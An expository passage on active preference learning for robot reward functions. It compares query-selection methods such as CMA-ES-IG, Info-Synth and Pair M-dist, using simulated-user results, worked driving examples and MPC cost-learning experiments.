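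CMA-ES is an evolutionary search that produces better candidates over time. It draws points from a normal distribution over the features, and the person ranks the corresponding trajectories. It then moves the distribution towards the features of the preferred trajectories and widens it in promising directions. The person sees the candidates improve but often finds them too similar to rank reliably.

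Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches in CMA-ES-IG. Their program draws many points from the evolving distribution, groups them into as many clusters as the question has options, and shows one trajectory from each cluster. The candidates improve as the distribution moves, and the clustering keeps them distinct. The program doesn't compute the exact information gain of every possible question, so the question it asks is a compromise rather than the most informative one.

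Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, tested an earlier version with 100 simulated people. Each ranked four trajectories at a time, 30 times. The table gives averages over the whole session, where "reward shown" is the average true reward of the trajectories in the questions:

| Method | Alignment, 8 features | Alignment, 32 features | Reward shown, 8 features | Reward shown, 32 features |
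|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CMA-ES | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

With eight features, information gain learned the weights slightly better and had the lowest regret. With 16 and 32 features, CMA-ES-IG did better on both measures. Information gain may have done badly there because its search and its estimate of the belief become less accurate in many dimensions, so the result doesn't mean that better trajectories are inherently more informative.

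The researchers also asked people to teach two real robots. One was an arm that handed over a marker, cup or spoon, and the other was a small social robot that used gestures to express happiness, sadness or anger. The 2024 paper reports that people found CMA-ES-IG more intuitive and easier to use than the earlier methods in both tasks. The 2026 paper also reports that non-expert users preferred CMA-ES-IG for finding the behaviour they wanted.

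## Choosing from a set compared with computing a new query

A program that renews its candidates still has to search them. It could instead compute the next query directly, as the 2017 method did by adjusting controls until the score stopped rising. Info-Synth, a method by Nadagouda and colleagues, replaces most of that search with a formula for where the two items in the best query should lie. The formula uses little more than the mean and spread of the current belief.

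### Where the best pair lies

Info-Synth uses the ideal-point model, which represents the person's preferences as a point w in the same space as the items and assumes they prefer whichever item is nearer to w. If the items were driving trajectories, w would be the person's favourite combination of speed and clearance, so a car could be too fast or too slow for them. With a linear reward, by contrast, more of a desirable feature is always better.

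Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, add noise by applying the softmax to the difference in squared distance:

P(p preferred to q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²)))

If k is constant, the modelled person becomes more reliable as the items move apart, so the program tends to choose pairs at opposite ends of the space. Nadagouda and colleagues think people also struggle to compare things that have little in common, so they replace k with 1/(σ₀√(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)), where σ₀ sets the overall noise.

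Suppose σ₀ is 0.1 and the person's ideal lies on the line through both items, one unit from their midpoint. If each item is also one unit from the midpoint, the person picks the nearer one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each item is either 0.01 or 100 units from the midpoint, they do so 57 per cent of the time.

To find the best pair, Nadagouda and colleagues assume that the belief about w is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and consider the two terms of mutual information separately:

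1. H(answer) is highest when both answers are equally likely. Centring the pair on μ achieves this, because every possible w then has an equally probable mirror image on the other side of μ that would give the opposite answer.
2. The average entropy given w is lowest when the person is likely to be much nearer to one item than to the other. The items should therefore lie along the direction in which the belief is most spread out, the principal eigenvector of Σ.
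3. A search over a single number then finds the best distance r from μ to each item. A rough solution is the square root of the total variance.

The answers can also be equally likely when the pair isn't centred on μ, if the boundary between the two items passes through μ. But moving the midpoint away from μ along that boundary puts both items further from where the person probably is, which makes the answers less reliable.

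Suppose the program estimates that someone's ideal speed is 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1, and their ideal clearance is 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best pair is roughly (9, 2) and (11, 2), which differ only in speed. Once the standard deviation for speed has fallen to 0.5, the speeds of the two items should differ by only about 1 metre per second.

The first two steps have precedents. Canal and colleagues proposed boundaries that pass through the mean and cut across the direction of greatest variance. In *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features*, Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2019) proved that, for a normal belief, such a boundary is the most informative of those through the mean. The distance between the items has no effect in their response model, so they had no reason to optimise it.

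### How much work the formula saves

Searching a pool takes work proportional to pairs × posterior samples × dimensions, while Info-Synth's formula takes work proportional to samples × dimensions². With 500 items, four dimensions and 1,000 samples, searching all 124,750 pairs takes about 499 million steps and the formula takes about 16,000. The overall speedup is smaller than this ratio, because both methods also have to draw the posterior samples.

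A program can get much of this reduction in computation while still choosing from the pool. Canal and colleagues compute the belief's mean and covariance once per round, then rank every pair by how close its boundary passes to the mean and how much the belief varies across that boundary. In the same example, this takes about 2 million steps. They tested the method on 10,000 foods, using simulated people who answered 80 questions each, and it performed about as well as ranking the pairs by mutual information.

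### Tests with simulated people

Nadagouda and colleagues placed items at random in a four-dimensional space and let simulated people answer 100 questions. Info-Synth located the people more accurately than an exhaustive search of 500 items. It also beat Chumbalov and colleagues' synthesis method when σ₀ was 0.1, though the two were very similar at 0.001. Chumbalov and colleagues' method was designed for a different response model, which puts it at a disadvantage. The averages cover only five trials.

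The layout of the items also favoured synthesis. Item coordinates ranged from −4 to 4, but the simulated people's coordinates ranged only from −1 to 1. On average, about two of the 500 items fall in that smaller region. As the belief narrows, the best questions compare items close together in that region, but the set has almost no items there. A set with more items there might have done much better.

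In Sadigh's experiment with a linear reward, synthesizing queries had no advantage over choosing them from a list once the programs could choose ψ freely. A suitable query is easier to find in a list when the reward is linear, because any pair of trajectories with the right feature difference will do, wherever the two lie. The ideal-point model also requires the pair to have the right midpoint.

The robot test used a simulated wheeled robot following a curved path. Its controller has three gains, which set how strongly it corrects errors along the path, to the side and in heading. The program searched for the best gains by comparing two sets of gains at a time. It used the logarithms of the gains because useful values can differ by orders of magnitude. An automated judge ran the robot with both sets and usually chose the one that kept the robot closer to the path.

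Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment, across different paths and starting errors. The pool method sometimes came close and was consistently better than random settings. The judge scored the robot's path rather than the distance between its gains and some ideal point, so Info-Synth worked well with a response model that was only approximately right. But no person took part, and the results don't show whether people could see the differences between the paths.

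### Finding a substitute in the set

If the person can judge only items that already exist, a program can compute the ideal pair and then replace each point in it with an available item. Chumbalov and colleagues choose the item nearest to each point. With a suitable index, this lookup takes time logarithmic in the number of items. They note that the boundary between the substitutes usually differs from the ideal one, and that the match improves as the set grows.

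Two items can each be near their targets and still form a poor pair. Take the ideal pair from the driving example, (9, 2) and (11, 2), and a set of four drives:

| Drive | Speed | Clearance | Distance to (9, 2) | Distance to (11, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.86 |
| B | 10.1 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.75 |
| C | 7.5 | 3.2 | 1.92 | 3.70 |
| D | 12.5 | 3.2 | 3.70 | 1.92 |

Nearest-neighbour substitution picks A and B. They differ by 3 metres in clearance, about which little uncertainty remains, and by only 0.2 metres per second in speed. C and D are slightly further from their targets but differ only in speed, as the ideal pair does. The belief's standard deviation across the boundary between the two items is 1 for C and D and only 0.12 for A and B.

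A program can reduce this risk by taking several neighbours of each target and scoring all their combinations by mutual information. This shortcut stalled with 100 items but not with 500 in the ten-dimensional test described earlier. A set of 100 items has only 4,950 pairs, compared with 124,750 for 500 items, so far fewer pairs happen to have the right direction and midpoint. Distance alone doesn't explain the difference, because the substitutes are far from their targets in both cases. By a rough calculation, the item nearest to the centre of the space would typically be 4.6 units away with 100 items and 3.9 with 500.

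Nadagouda and colleagues' alternative, Pair M-dist, treats each pair as a single point with twice as many coordinates as one item. It measures how far each pair is from the ideal pair using a Mahalanobis distance, in which the matrix M described earlier weights some directions more heavily than others. Moving both items together, which shifts their midpoint, can therefore affect the distance more than moving them apart by the same amount. The program keeps the closest pairs and scores only those by mutual information.

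Pair M-dist did about as well as exhaustive search in that test, even with 100 items, and chose its questions faster. If it kept a tenth of the pairs and used 1,000 samples, it would need about 5.5 million steps instead of 49.5 million. The researchers gave the neighbour method roughly the same amount of computation, so it didn't stall early for lack of computation. These results come from only five trials.

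Computing M in many dimensions takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use a simpler filter in that case, Pair Opt-dist. It adds two penalties, one for a pair whose midpoint is away from μ and one for a pair whose difference doesn't match the ideal difference. They tested it on a dataset of people's choices between two summaries of the same online post, with each summary represented by 128 numbers. When the filter kept 60 per cent of the available pairs, the program predicted one person's choices about as well as exhaustive search did, in much less time. Keeping 20 per cent was even faster but took slightly more questions to reach the same accuracy.

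The program can pair two summaries only if they describe the same post, just as two robot trajectories in a pair should come from the same scenario.

### A pool and a synthesis method for the same controller

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on trajectories. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short trajectory that minimises a cost, carries out the first action and plans again. The program learns the cost from comparisons, so the cost serves as a negative reward.

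The simulated system consisted of three objects connected by springs, with forces applied to the outer two. The simulated person preferred whichever trajectory brought the objects to rest sooner and, if the times were equal, the one with the smaller peak force. The researchers generated trajectories with ten controllers that had randomly chosen cost functions. Each method started with 20 labelled pairs and then received answers to 20 more questions.

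The pool method chose its questions from 280 prepared pairs, using the score

min{P(A preferred), P(B preferred)} × diversity

The first factor is volume removal computed from a single estimate of the cost, so it also favors pairs of nearly identical trajectories. The researchers therefore included the distance between the two trajectories in the diversity factor, along with the distance to the nearest pair already labeled.

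Their synthesis method picks a starting state far from the earlier ones, runs the controller learned so far, and has the person compare the result with that of a randomly chosen earlier controller. It doesn't optimise an information score, and it is closer to APRIL, which compares each new policy with the best behaviour so far, than to Info-Synth.

The researchers compared the resulting controllers with one trained on all 300 labels, using 200 starting states:

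| | Pool method, 40 labels | Synthesis method, 40 labels | All 300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean settling time (time steps) | 8.48 | 9.55 | 8.86 |
| Longest settling time (time steps) | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Starting states where preferred to the 300-label controller | 101 | 98 | – |
| Of these, decided by peak force after a tie | 35 | 61 | – |

The two methods look equally good by number of wins, but the pool method's controller won on speed more often. It settled faster than the 300-label controller from 66 starting states, compared with only 37 for the synthesis method's controller. The synthesis method's controller won mostly by using less force when settling times were tied.

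El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that their synthesis method has no exploration term and can get stuck. So although it settles more slowly, this doesn't show that computing an informative query would do worse than searching a pool for one.

With a real person answering, each method could require up to 20 comparisons beyond its 40 labels. In every round, the researchers trained the cost function twice from different starting values and kept the version whose longest settling time on ten test states was shorter. They acknowledge that a real person would have to compare the two controllers.

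Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. An earlier study of the same system, *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025), trained cost functions on random pairs drawn from 50 trajectories. The resulting control was 11 per cent worse than the optimum after 60 comparisons and 23 per cent worse after 100, although more data should normally help.

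### From a point in feature space to a motion

Info-Synth's formula returns two points that a robot may not be able to turn into behaviour. In the driving example, one point is a drive at 11 metres per second with exactly 2 metres of clearance. On a narrow road, there may be no controls that produce that combination. Even if there are, the formula only finds the points quickly, and the program still has to solve the difficult optimisation over controls to reach them.

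The gain-tuning test avoids this problem because the program computes controller gains instead of trajectories. The controller can run with any three positive gains, so every computed query corresponds to some motion, even if it is a bad one. MPC also avoids the problem, because the planner considers only trajectories that obey the system's dynamics and limits. In both cases, however, the program cannot directly choose the features that the person sees.

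A program can also learn which motions are plausible. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a 2019 paper, describes a method that trains a model of the environment on trajectories from random policies. The program then optimises synthetic trajectories while penalising those to which the model assigns low probability. This lets it show behaviour that would rarely occur in the training environment. But the model is trained only on what the random policies encountered, so the method still depends on what the prepared data covers.

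*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) departs furthest from choosing queries from a set. Its method computes the desired feature difference and constructs two trajectories to match, like the options in a "would you rather" question. This suits people who can judge hypothetical outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular robot could produce either trajectory.

For a linear reward, the formula also has to change. The program has to choose ψ perpendicular to the mean so that the boundary w·ψ = 0 passes through the mean. Shifting the midpoint of the pair can't achieve this, because the boundary always passes through the origin. If the estimated weights are (0.5, 0.5), ψ should point along (1, −1), so that the person is offered a trade of one feature for an equal amount of the other, and both trajectories have the same reward under the current estimate. With more than two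 features, many directions are perpendicular to the mean, and the program should favour the one in which the weights are most uncertain. It also shouldn't choose trajectories that are closer together as the belief narrows, because under the softmax a larger difference makes the answer more reliable.

A robot could combine this calculation with a candidate set. It would rank the stored feature differences by how nearly perpendicular they are to the mean and how much w·ψ varies over the belief, then compute mutual information only for the top-ranked ones. With 500,000 pairs, four features and 1,000 samples, a full search takes about 2 billion steps, while ranking all the pairs and fully scoring the top 1 per cent would take about 28 million. Every question would still show a motion that the robot can perform. Neither Canal and colleagues nor Nadagouda and colleagues tested this version, and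 the ranking might discard good questions early on, when the belief is far from a normal distribution.
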